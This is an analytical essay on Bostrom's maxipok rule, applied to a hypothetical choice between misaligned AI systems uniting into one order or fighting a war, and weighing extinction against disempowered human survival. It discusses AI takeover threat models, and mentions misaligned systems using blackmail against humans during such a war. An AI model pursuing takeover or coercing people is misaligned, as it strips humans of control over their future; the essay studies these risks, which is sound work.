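# Maxipok and the choice between AI war and AI unification

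## The maxipok rule and the two futures compared

Maxipok is an ethical rule of thumb that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It tells anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, hence the name. Bostrom meant it to help people set priorities, such as which dangers deserve research and money. In principle, it also applies to a bleaker case. Suppose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals conflict with human interests have become far more powerful than humans, and that only two futures remain. In one, the systems act together as a single order, under which humans almost certainly never flourish again. In the other, the systems fight a war that probably kills everyone but might set humans free. Someone who accepts maxipok has to say which future is better.

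### The rule and its origin

The standard wording of the maxipok rule, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is that people should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe either brings Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or drastically and permanently reduces how well it could go on to develop.

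An existential catastrophe must do permanent damage, so a disaster from which humanity recovers does not count, however terrible it is for the people who live through it. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason to suppose that the boundaries of a biological species match what is valuable. Extinction is only one of his four classes of existential catastrophe; in the other three, intelligent life may survive with its prospects ruined.

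Bostrom first stated the rule, in almost the same words, in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called it "a kind of satisficing rule". To satisfice is to accept any result that is good enough rather than seek the best. The label fits only half of maxipok, which accepts any outcome above a threshold but requires making the probability of such an outcome as high as possible.

In 2003 Bostrom gave the underlying argument a utilitarian form in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that every year of delay in settling the reachable universe prevents an enormous number of happy lives, but concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety, meaning the probability that the settlement happens at all, than about speed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of maxipok, quotes his claim that for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare and is neutral about risk, minimizing existential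 risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

### Why the size of the future dominates

For his argument in the 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that a human life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He does not defend these assumptions, and he allows that one could relax them.

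If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at any time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. Expected value weights the value of each outcome by its probability, so an act that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. This cautious figure leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including both raises Bostrom's lower bound to 10⁵² lives. He then assumes that this bound has only a 1% chance of being right and that the risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He writes that the gain is a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his premises gives 10³⁰ lives, so if his figure is a slip, it understates his case.

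Bostrom borrows an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the second destroys all the history that could still have followed.

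To get from these magnitudes to the rule takes one further step. Let p be the probability of an OK outcome if someone performs a given act, V the average value of the OK outcomes, and u the average value of the catastrophes. Then:

Expected value = pV + (1 − p)u = u + p(V − u)

If V is far above u, and both stay roughly the same whatever the person does, then the person can only raise expected value by raising p. Maximizing expected value is then the same as maximizing the probability of an OK outcome. Bostrom says that the right decision reduces to following maxipok only "given certain assumptions", and his critics dispute whether those assumptions hold.

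Bostrom does not think the danger is remote, and if he is right, the size of the stakes matters more in practice. In 2002 he gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10–20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question.

### Limits of the rule, and the contrast with maximin

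Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He restricts it to action out of impersonal concern for humankind, so it has no bearing on what a parent owes a child. It is meant to direct scarce altruism to where it achieves most. In a note, he adds that such reasoning has unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. The second problem is relevant here because the choice between AI war and AI unification depends on a small chance of human freedom.

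He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One could be beneficial if it preempted a worse one that would certainly have happened. This matters here because some kind of catastrophe may be nearly certain in both AI futures. Maxipok does not rank catastrophes, so a painless extinction and a long, miserable captivity both count only as failures to reach an OK outcome.

People sometimes confuse maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. (John Rawls used the same name for a different principle, about the prospects of the worst-off class in a society, which Bostrom does not criticize.) Bostrom objects to maximin because no act can rule out extinction. For all anyone knows, a change in the state of the vacuum began a billion years ago in a remote galaxy and is about to reach the Earth. Sudden extinction is therefore a possible result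 of every option, so under maximin people should choose whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near. Bostrom says this would mean everyone should start partying, a conclusion he finds tempting but implausible.

Under maximin, only the worst possible outcome of a single AI order and the worst possible outcome of a war matter, so a small chance that humans end up free gets no weight. Under maxipok, a chance of an OK outcome counts in proportion to its size, and nothing else about the two futures matters.

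### Misaligned AI and the single order

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, though it need not hate anyone. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, a person asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by converting all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that a misaligned superintelligence does not consider human interests and that humans have little chance of protecting themselves against it.

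A unified AI order is a world in which misaligned systems of this kind act as one decision-maker. It is a singleton, Bostrom's (2006) term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton can still contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would be singletons.

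The systems could reach a unified order if one defeats the others or if they merge. To win, a system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines more narrowly as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Both routes appear in the scenario AI 2027, according to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many. In that scenario, the AI of a fictional company, OpenBrain, either takes over the world alone or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and divides the world with it.

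A treaty creates a singleton only if the parties can no longer break it, or if any attempt to break it would fail. Otherwise, no authority at the top has the power to suppress a threat. Rival systems that have agreed to a truce but could resume fighting are still in a standoff.

Singletons can be good, bad or neutral, so the danger of a unified AI order comes from wrong goals rather than from unity itself. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and better-run societies serve as a model for reform. Bostrom points out that none of these mechanisms operates in a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." He adds that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. If so, humans who fail to flourish at the start of a misaligned order would have no later chance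 to do so.

### War among the systems

AI war is violent conflict among misaligned systems with different goals, none of which yet controls the rest. Here the term covers a range of situations, the mildest of which is an armed standoff with little or no fighting. Wu (2022) describes such a standoff in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. He supposes that competing systems with different goals each hold only partial power over the world, that none can destroy or control another, and that this situation lasts for a significant time, though not forever.

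Bostrom notes that even when war never breaks out, rivals put resources into arms and miss chances to collaborate. A standoff can also be unstable. In his 2002 discussion of states armed with molecular nanotechnology, Bostrom says that each side may have a dominant incentive to keep adding weapons, or a dominant incentive to strike first. These incentives depend on the weapons rather than on who holds them, so they would also apply to AI systems with similar weapons.

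Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about a case further along the range. *The Polarity Problem*, their draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several would be safer for humanity, describes long and ineffectual warfare in which humanity becomes a "civilian casualty" of a conflict between others. Total war is at the far end of the range, with each system trying to destroy its rivals by any available means on a planet that humans also need.

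Division among AI systems does not by itself give humans any power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that systems of comparable capability that compete and cooperate in complicated ways can still produce an existential catastrophe, because the test for one is whether humans have been left out of power.

War is also unlikely to be permanent. Bostrom thinks that fighting between major powers would probably end for good at some point, by treaty or conquest, and in the 2006 paper he judges it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. An AI war may thus be a slower and more violent way to reach a unified order. For humans to gain from it, something has to happen during the war, or in the settlement at the end, that a peaceful unification would not have allowed. That condition is easier to meet than it seems, however.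 By Parfit's reckoning, a war that killed 99% of people and left the rest free and able to rebuild would be a horror but not an existential catastrophe, so it would count as an OK outcome under maxipok.

### What the choice stipulates

The comparison assumes that AI war and a unified AI order are the only two options. It also assumes that the chance of human flourishing is close to zero under the unified order and small but larger under AI war. Flourishing here means that humans and their descendants live well and hold a substantial share of control over their future.

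These are strong stipulations, and misalignment alone does not justify them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that a misaligned system would not necessarily cause catastrophe even if it were vastly more powerful than humans. The paper considers a series of worlds in which the human position gets steadily weaker. In the first, humans can impose credible sanctions. In the second, the local superintelligence is beyond sanction but has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. In the third it has no rivals, and in the last it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. A near-zero chance under one AI order therefore depends on assumptions about that order's interests as well as its strength.

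With no third option, the choice excludes most of what people hope for, including a singleton with good goals and a peaceful world of many AI systems trading under human law. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, much writing on the economics of advanced AI takes that peaceful world for granted. Humans can no longer decline to build the systems or switch them off. This choice also differs from the one Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss. In their main thought experiment, one superintelligence in ten shares human values, so a world with many of them contains some advocates for humanity. Here, all the systems are indifferent or hostile to humans, who can hope only for what they gain from conflicts among them.

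The stipulated chances are also chances of flourishing, whereas maxipok is about OK outcomes. Humans might live on in comfort without any power over their future, and *Beyond Existential Risk* classes one such world as an existential catastrophe. In that world, which the paper says has almost no value, a misaligned superintelligence conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Others may disagree, and the ranking of the two futures could depend on whether such a world counts as OK.

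Even if war is the better future, it does not follow that anyone may start one. Maxipok leaves room for other moral ends, and a duty not to start a war that will probably kill everyone is an obvious candidate. Bostrom also warns that people could use speculative talk about risk to rationalize self-serving aggression, which could increase existential risk. But he does not rule out force. In the 2002 paper he argues that states should stay ready to act preemptively as a last resort, for example against a country that refuses to regulate a technology with which a lone psychopath could destroy the biosphere. Part of that argument applies to the AI case, where doing nothing is also nearly hopeless. However, Bostrom wants the intervention to be no greater than needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and nobody could hold a war among superintelligent systems to that limit.

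## What the rule recommends, worked through with numbers

Whether anyone may start an AI war is one question, and whether war is the better of the two futures is another. The argument that maxipok favours war has four premises:

1. Anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximize the probability of an OK outcome.
2. Disempowered survival is not an OK outcome. (Disempowered survival means that humans live on, in comfort or not, but permanently without control over the wider future or a substantial share of its resources.)
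3. The AI order is not an OK outcome on its own account, whatever the systems make of the world.
4. AI war gives a higher probability of an OK outcome than a unified AI order does.

It follows that anyone acting out of such concern should prefer the war.

Premises 1 and 4 yield the conclusion without the other two. But the choice stipulates only that war gives humans a better chance of flourishing. That makes an OK outcome more likely only if an outcome cannot be OK without human flourishing. Premise 2 rules out an acceptable life for humans without power, and premise 3 rules out an AI civilization worth having for its own sake.

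Someone who accepts the rule can still resist the conclusion. They could reject premise 2 if they think that humans kept like giant pandas would do quite well. They could doubt premise 3 because Bostrom's definition covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include AI systems. They could also dispute premise 4. One view in *sufficiently many godzillas as an alignment strategy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that a war between aligned and misaligned systems may be worse than a single misaligned system, which might preserve humans because they are useful to it. Premise 1, the rule itself, may be unsound if outcomes come in degrees. The following sections test the premises in this order.

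### An illustrative case

The numbers below are an illustration. Nobody has estimated these probabilities, and nothing in the argument depends on their being realistic.

| Future | Human flourishing | Disempowered survival | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified AI order | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10% |
| AI war | 3% | 27% | 70% |

The columns sort outcomes by the permanent condition humans end up in, regardless of how they got there. If one system wins the war and keeps the remaining humans as a curiosity, that counts as disempowered survival in the war row, even though the world is now unified. If the war kills nearly everyone but the survivors rebuild in freedom and prosper, that counts as flourishing. The three columns cover every possibility, so each row adds up to 100%.

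On the strict reading of maxipok, disempowered survival is an existential catastrophe, so only the first column contains OK outcomes. The unified order has a 0.1% chance of an OK outcome and the war has a 3% chance, so the rule recommends the war.

On the inclusive reading, disempowered survival is an OK outcome, so the first two columns both count. The unified order now has a 90% chance of an OK outcome and the war has a 30% chance, so the rule recommends unification.

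Going from the unified order to the war lowers the probability of disempowered survival by 62.9 percentage points, raising extinction by 60 points and flourishing by 2.9. On the strict reading, the increase in extinction doesn't matter because disempowered survival is already a failure, while on the inclusive reading, the increase in flourishing doesn't matter because disempowered survival is already an OK outcome. Most people would want to weigh the 60 points against the 2.9 before choosing, but they can't do so under either reading of the rule.

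### The general conditions

The verdicts do not depend on these particular figures. Let f be the probability of human flourishing, d the probability of disempowered survival and x the probability of extinction, with a subscript U for the unified AI order and W for AI war. Then maxipok favours war:

- on the strict reading, if f_W > f_U;
- on the inclusive reading, if f_W + d_W > f_U + d_U.

Since f + d + x = 1 in each future, the inclusive condition is the same as x_W < x_U. Following the strict reading therefore means maximizing the chance that humans flourish, while following the inclusive reading means minimizing the chance that they die out.

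The two aims often coincide. If either war or unification offered both a better chance of flourishing and a lower risk of extinction than the other, maxipok would favour it on both readings. Whether disempowered survival counts as OK affects the choice only when the future with the better chance of flourishing also carries the greater risk of extinction.

The two readings could also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose a unified order has no use for humans and usually removes them, but occasionally sets them free. Suppose the alternative is a long armed standoff in which every system keeps a human workforce and none ever frees it. The order might then have the higher f and the standoff the lower x, in which case maxipok would recommend unification on the strict reading and the standoff on the inclusive reading. So the strict reading does not inherently favour war. It favours war in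 the illustrative case because war has the larger chance of flourishing in those figures.

Both conditions assume premise 3 and count human extinction as a failure in every case. But an AI civilization that outlived humanity and was good in its own right might be an OK outcome. If so, part of x would move to the OK side of both comparisons, and part of d would also move there on the strict reading. Unification might then be the better choice on the strict reading, even though war would still give humans the better chance of flourishing.

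### Differences the rule ignores

Maxipok does not rank catastrophes by how bad they are. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose that the 27% chance of disempowered survival after a war meant a future like that for humans, while disempowered humans under the unified order lived in comfort. On the strict reading, maxipok would still favour the war, because the chance of an OK outcome would still be 3% with the war and 0.1% with unification. On the inclusive reading, the future of suffering would even count towards the war's 30% chance of an OK outcome, unless that reading made an exception for misery.

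In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom acknowledges that some fates may be worse than death and allows for risks of "hellish severity", but he doesn't explore them. Such risks are relevant to a war among AI systems. The LessWrong discussion includes the claim that a misaligned system would have an incentive to use blackmail in such a war. If the system carried out a sufficiently cruel threat, its victims could be worse off than if they had died.

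The rule also ignores the size of the gap between the two chances of flourishing. If a harsher war had a 0.11% chance of leading to flourishing and otherwise killed everyone, maxipok on the strict reading would still favour it over the unified order, because 0.11% is more than 0.1%. Choosing this war would raise the chance of flourishing by one in ten thousand. It would also eliminate an 89.9% chance of surviving without power and raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 99.89%.

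A defender of maxipok can reply that one chance in ten thousand matters when the stakes are high enough. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, it is worth 10¹² lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. However, that figure covers only life on Earth, and an AI order could in principle keep just as many powerless humans there for just as long. To justify the harsher war, the defender must either claim that lives without power are worth almost nothing or appeal to the far larger number of lives that settling space would allow. Both arguments depend on how much each outcome is worth, including the break-even value of disempowered survival, and maxipok was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

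In practice, nobody could know the chances well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.11%. Bostrom takes probability here to mean roughly the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, and he stresses that the observer must allow for mistakes. When an analysis gives an event an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw may easily be much greater than that. He makes the point about catastrophes, but it applies equally to a small chance of something good.

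For illustration, suppose that if the analysis of either future is badly flawed, humans have a 10% chance of flourishing in it. Suppose also that the chance of such a flaw is 6% for the unified order and 5% for the harsher war. The corrected chances of flourishing are then:

Unified order: 0.94 × 0.1% + 0.06 × 10% ≈ 0.69%

Harsher war: 0.95 × 0.11% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.60%

The ranking of the two has reversed, and almost all of the remaining chance comes from the possibility of error. The same correction raises the original war's chance from 3% to 3.35%, still well above the unified order's. So a sensible follower of the strict reading would not risk humanity's survival on a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point between two rough guesses. But caution about estimates only changes the numbers that go into the rule. If the corrected chances still differed by a hundredth of a point, the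 strict reading would still recommend the option with the larger chance, however much less likely it made survival.

The inclusive reading has an equally awkward case. Suppose war offered an 89% chance of flourishing and an 11% chance of extinction, while the unified order stayed as it is in the table. The rule would recommend unification, because its chance of an OK outcome would be 90%, compared with 89% for war. Humanity would give up an 89% chance of flourishing, and accept almost certain powerlessness if it survived, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Probably few people who care about the long-term future would take that trade.

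The problem in all these cases is that the table has three kinds of outcome but the rule distinguishes only two. Reducing three to two does little harm if the outcomes within each group are close in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the claim that, whatever anyone does, almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best. According to the paper, Dichotomy is the main defence of maxipok and would indeed support the rule given some fairly innocuous further assumptions, including that differences in value within each group are very small compared with the difference between the groups. If disempowered survival lies in the middle, putting it in either group distorts the comparison.

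### The same case under maximin

Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes, and it gives no clear answer here. If extinction is the worst outcome in the table, the two futures tie, because it is possible in both. They would still tie if the risk of extinction were one in a billion under the unified order and 99% in the war, because the ranking does not depend on how likely the worst outcome is.

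One way to break the tie is to ask, as in Bostrom's objection to maximin, which option is better if extinction is coming anyway. A unified order might leave humans in peace for years before killing them, while a war would probably frighten and injure them first. Maximin would then favour unification, but only because the last days would be more pleasant, not because of the 89.9% chance of survival.

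The result changes again if some forms of disempowered survival are worse than extinction. In the table, the original war and the unified order could both include such an outcome, so they might tie once more. The harsher war leaves no disempowered survivors, so its worst outcome is extinction. Maximin, a rule usually associated with caution, would therefore recommend the harsher war over the other two options, even though its 99.89% risk of extinction is the highest of the three.

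### Why a target can justify a gamble

The threshold in maxipok determines how the rule treats risk. The outcomes in the table rank from extinction at the bottom, through disempowered survival, to flourishing at the top. The unified order has nearly all its probability in the middle, whereas the war spreads it towards both ends. In this loose sense, the war has higher variance.

If the target is flourishing, the middle outcome falls short of it. Someone who cares only about reaching the target loses nothing by going from the middle to the bottom and gains by going to the top, so the wider spread is attractive. If the target is survival in any form, the middle already meets it, so the wider spread brings no benefit at the top and a serious loss at the bottom. *down by 30*, a post on LessWrong, recommends the first kind of reasoning to anyone in the position of a football team that is far behind,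 which should call plays that will probably fail but gain a lot if they work. A team that is comfortably ahead has no reason to call such plays, and a team that is behind has no reason to take risks that cannot win the game. Similarly, a war with a 0.05% chance of flourishing and a 99.95% chance of extinction would rank below the unified order even on the strict reading.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved an exact result of this kind in gambling theory. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, illustrates it with a gambler who makes even-money bets until she either reaches a fixed target or has nothing left. Suppose she has 1 unit, needs 4, and wins each bet with probability 0.4. If she stakes everything each time, she needs two wins in a row, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. If she stakes one unit at a time, her chance of reaching the target is (1.5 − 1)/(1.5⁴ − 1), or about 0.12,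 where 1.5 is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are against her, no strategy beats "bold play", which means staking everything she has or as much as she needs to reach the target, whichever is less. A long series of small bets at bad odds tends to use up her money. Small bets are better at good odds. If she wins each bet with probability 0.6, staking one unit at a time gives her a chance of about 0.42, compared with 0.36 for bold play. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, show why someone might care only about the target by imagining a debtor whose loan shark will kill him unless he repays in full by a deadline. The theorem is only an analogy for the AI case, since it assumes independent bets at fixed odds. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* reports a later result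 by Dubins that bold play need not be best if the chance of winning varies with the gambler's fortune, even if it is always below one half.

Under maxipok, the same gamble can be right or wrong depending on the safe option's chance of an OK outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks readers to imagine a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at any time are free and wonderfully happy. The alternative is a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction in the near term and a 0.1% chance of an even better future. The paper reports the common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. The gamble is also wrong under maxipok, because the guaranteed future is certain to be OK. If the safe option is instead the unified AI order from the table, then on the strict reading it has only a 0.1% chance of an OK outcome. The gamble has the same chance, so any improvement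 in its odds would make it the better choice.

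## Whether disempowered survival counts as acceptable

In the illustrative case, the unified AI order ends in disempowered survival about nine times in ten. Maxipok favours that order if disempowered survival is an OK outcome and favours the war if it isn't. The argument for war therefore depends heavily on premise 2, that such survival is not OK. This premise covers very different lives, from confinement in a cage to freedom to roam a planet, and it is easier to accept for some of them than for others.

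### What people lose when they lose power

Bales (2024) points out in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that "power" has at least two meanings. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things they would not otherwise do. A person has power to achieve their own ends to the extent that they can carry out a broad range of actions, and Bales is mainly interested in the actions that go into building a flourishing life. If a master gains illegitimate power over a servant, the servant loses power. But if a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, both she and her patients can do more than before. So even if AI systems have become powerful, that does not by itself show that humans have become powerless.

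Bales then describes three ways humans could be powerless. Domination means living under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilization. A human dictator who decided everything on a whim would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding.

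Disempowered survival always involves disenfranchisement, but not necessarily incapacitation. Whether it involves domination depends partly on what counts as domination. Bales cites the philosopher Philip Pettit for the view that merely being able to control others illegitimately is enough. On that view, an AI order that could do whatever it liked with humans would dominate them even if it left them alone forever. The hard case for premise 2 is therefore a population that lives well, has no say in the wider future, and depends on the restraint of systems it cannot influence.

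### Bostrom's four classes and two tests

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "technological maturity" to mean a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
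- Flawed realization: mature technology arrives, but the future that comes with it is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

Under a unified AI order, disempowered survival is a flawed realization rather than stagnation, if it is a catastrophe at all. The humans may never have mature technology of their own, but Bostrom's "humanity" is broad enough to include machines, and he says in a note that a superintelligent machine civilization would count as technologically mature if it could rapidly invent the technologies in question. This makes the classification harder to settle, because calling a future a flawed realization requires a judgement about what is valuable, whereas Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms.

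Bostrom calls a future dismally flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that people could otherwise have realized, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right later. He expects general agreement that a future is flawed if a small human population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. In a less obvious case, he allows that a future with vast numbers of very happy minds could still be flawed because it lacked some other crucial ingredient, so the happiness of disempowered humans would not be enough to make their future acceptable.

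Bostrom does not say how small a "small part" is, but Greaves (2023) suggests figures for a similar threshold in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and says a large fraction might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. A future would then be acceptable if it kept at least a tenth of the possible value under the first figure, or at least half under the second.

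### From the zoo to the galaxy

Suppose AI systems keep a few thousand humans the way a zoo keeps animals, safe and well fed in enclosures, and decide who breeds. These humans are incapacitated as well as disenfranchised. This future is dismally flawed on almost any view of what matters, because they have lost most of what people value in their lives and there are very few of them.

Bales describes a much milder case, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. The systems might allow this because they care slightly about humans, or because humans have weapons destructive enough that taking the Earth isn't worth the risk. Bales says humanity would still be largely disenfranchised, since it would have no say in most of what civilization did. He leaves somewhat open whether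 this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how undesirable the situation is.

If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a future in which humans live comfortably on Earth while AI systems control everything beyond it is almost as bad as extinction. Bostrom cautiously estimated 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, and he put the number at 10⁵² for a future with space settlement and digital minds. Humanity confined to Earth would keep one part in 10³⁶ of that value, assuming nothing the AI systems do with the rest has value.

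Giving humans far more territory hardly changes this result. Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that a civilization starting from Earth could settle about four billion galaxies. If humans held the whole Milky Way and AI systems held the rest, humans would have about one four-billionth of the total. They would need 400 million galaxies to keep a tenth of the possible value, and two billion to keep half. On this view of value, the test, applied consistently, puts a free human civilization spanning a hundred billion stars in the same class as the zoo.

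Many people will take that as a reason to doubt that value grows in this way. Value may instead have an upper limit, which a good society on one planet might come close to. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a guaranteed future of a hundred billion free and happy people, which it calls "Common-sense utopia", and says that common sense gives this future at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one. A comfortable Earth under an AI order could have much of what makes that utopia attractive, including peace, a variety of cultures and a restored environment. Its people would not be free to live beyond the Earth, and they would depend on the AI order for their safety. These are real losses, but it is hard to believe that they remove nine-tenths of the value.

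So the zoo fails the test on either view, while the comfortable Earth and the human galaxy fail only if value keeps growing with resources. Bales raises the same issue when he asks how far morality is "insatiable", meaning that it requires people to devote vast resources to moral ends whenever they can.

### Captivity that might end

The irremediability test is a separate issue. Disempowered survival is permanent by definition, and the illustrative table sorts outcomes by humans' final condition, so if humans regain power after ten thousand years without it, that outcome counts as flourishing. A chance of regaining power is therefore a chance of an OK outcome, even on the strict reading.

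Suppose that whoever drew up the table overlooked some of this chance. In both futures, a fraction r of the outcomes listed as disempowered survival would really end in freedom. On the strict reading, the chances of an OK outcome would then be:

Unified AI order: 0.1% + 89.9% × r

AI war: 3% + 27% × r

The unified order has the better chance of an acceptable outcome when r is greater than 2.9/62.9, or about 4.6%. If one in twenty of these captivities eventually ended, unification would therefore be the better choice under maxipok, even if captivity itself were counted as unacceptable.

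Over a long enough period, even a very small chance of regaining control adds up. If humans had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining control each century, they would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 100,000 years. They might die out first, but even if the risk of extinction were 1% per century, ten times the chance of regaining control, they would still regain it about one time in eleven. Bostrom makes the related point that the longer a civilization stays at a fixed level of technology, the more likely it is that something will move it off that level, up or down.

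The result is very different if the order gets better at holding on to power. If the chance of release started at one in a thousand per century and halved every century, the total chance of release ever happening would be no more than 0.2%. A singleton with superintelligent surveillance might well improve that fast, and the stipulation that humans almost certainly never flourish under the unified order assumes something similar. In the illustrative case, then, the strict reading favours war only if the order's control over humanity is very close to perfect.

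Disempowered people's beliefs are a poor guide to whether their survival counts as acceptable. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Given its evidence, a resistance movement could rationally keep hoping for as long as humanity lasted. Greaves says that, intuitively, the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, not when people discover that they cannot remove it.

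### The case for calling it a catastrophe

*Beyond Existential Risk* compares disempowered humans to giant pandas, which live where humans let them, in numbers that humans are willing to support. The comparison vividly illustrates the claim that survival is not enough, but it is a weaker argument for premise 2 than it looks. The future in the example is catastrophic because MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that it has almost no value. Someone who thinks that conserved humans could have lives of great value can accept the example and still reject the premise.

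The philosopher Toby Ord calls such fates unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he describes "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has enslaved people into extremely constrained lives and humanity may have lost the potential to escape. This world is wretched and permanent, so it is closer to the zoo than to the comfortable Earth. But Ord's general definition of an existential catastrophe, which *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and this does not require wretchedness. By that standard, present comfort does not rule out a catastrophe, because what matters is everything that humans and their descendants could have gone on to do.

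Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to people who are comfortable. They describe how humans could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments would replace people with cheaper and better machines, and an economy or state that no longer needed its people's work, taxes or cooperation would have less reason to serve them. In what the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may keep considerable wealth while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They argue that even if the quality of life never fell below its current level, humanity would lose enormous potential because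 people could no longer direct resources to ends they chose.

They worry partly that comfort may not last, because people with no power may eventually be unable to feed or protect themselves. That is a good reason to expect more extinctions under a unified order, but the table already counts extinction separately. The worry gives no reason to value the survivors' lives less in the cases where comfort does last. Premise 2 therefore depends on the other part of their argument, about lost potential.

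Nesov gives the clearest account of what that loss would be, because he sets aside nearly every other harm. He supposes that AI systems care about humans a little, roughly as humans might care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses that they could easily spare. Since these systems have no use for human labour, they have no motive to mistreat humans as factory farms mistreat animals. Human life could be as good as a superintelligence can make it with the resources that humans receive. The one lasting harm is the limit on those resources. The systems need very little to provide good government and advanced medicine, but they cannot use any matter that they give to humans.

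Nesov considers this limit a serious harm. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so people who wanted to extend their own minds could never match the strongest AI systems. After the stars have burned out, a small stock of resources would also mean shorter lives or fewer of them. In another post, *Levels of Doom*, he says that a future good for humanity would give biological humans the resources and freedom to become more than human if they chose, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". Allowing a few humans to become powerful but purely ornamental would not meet this standard.

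This argument does not depend on who governs. Nesov assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, even if people fully succeed in giving the superintelligence good goals. On his view, the futures differ in how much humans receive and how far they can grow. Someone who objects to any superintelligent government would have to count almost every future Nesov thinks possible as a catastrophe, including the ones most people hope for.

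Some reasons for premise 2 do not involve adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. The project includes the search for a more just society, scientific knowledge and the arts, as well as people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom infers that an existential catastrophe would end this project or drastically limit it. But much of it could continue if disempowered humans lived comfortably on Earth. People could raise children, write novels and argue about justice, although machines would presumably do the most advanced science. Loyalty to the project gives a strong reason to avoid extinction and a weaker one to avoid comfortable disempowerment, so it does not support putting the two in the same class.

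### The case for calling it acceptable

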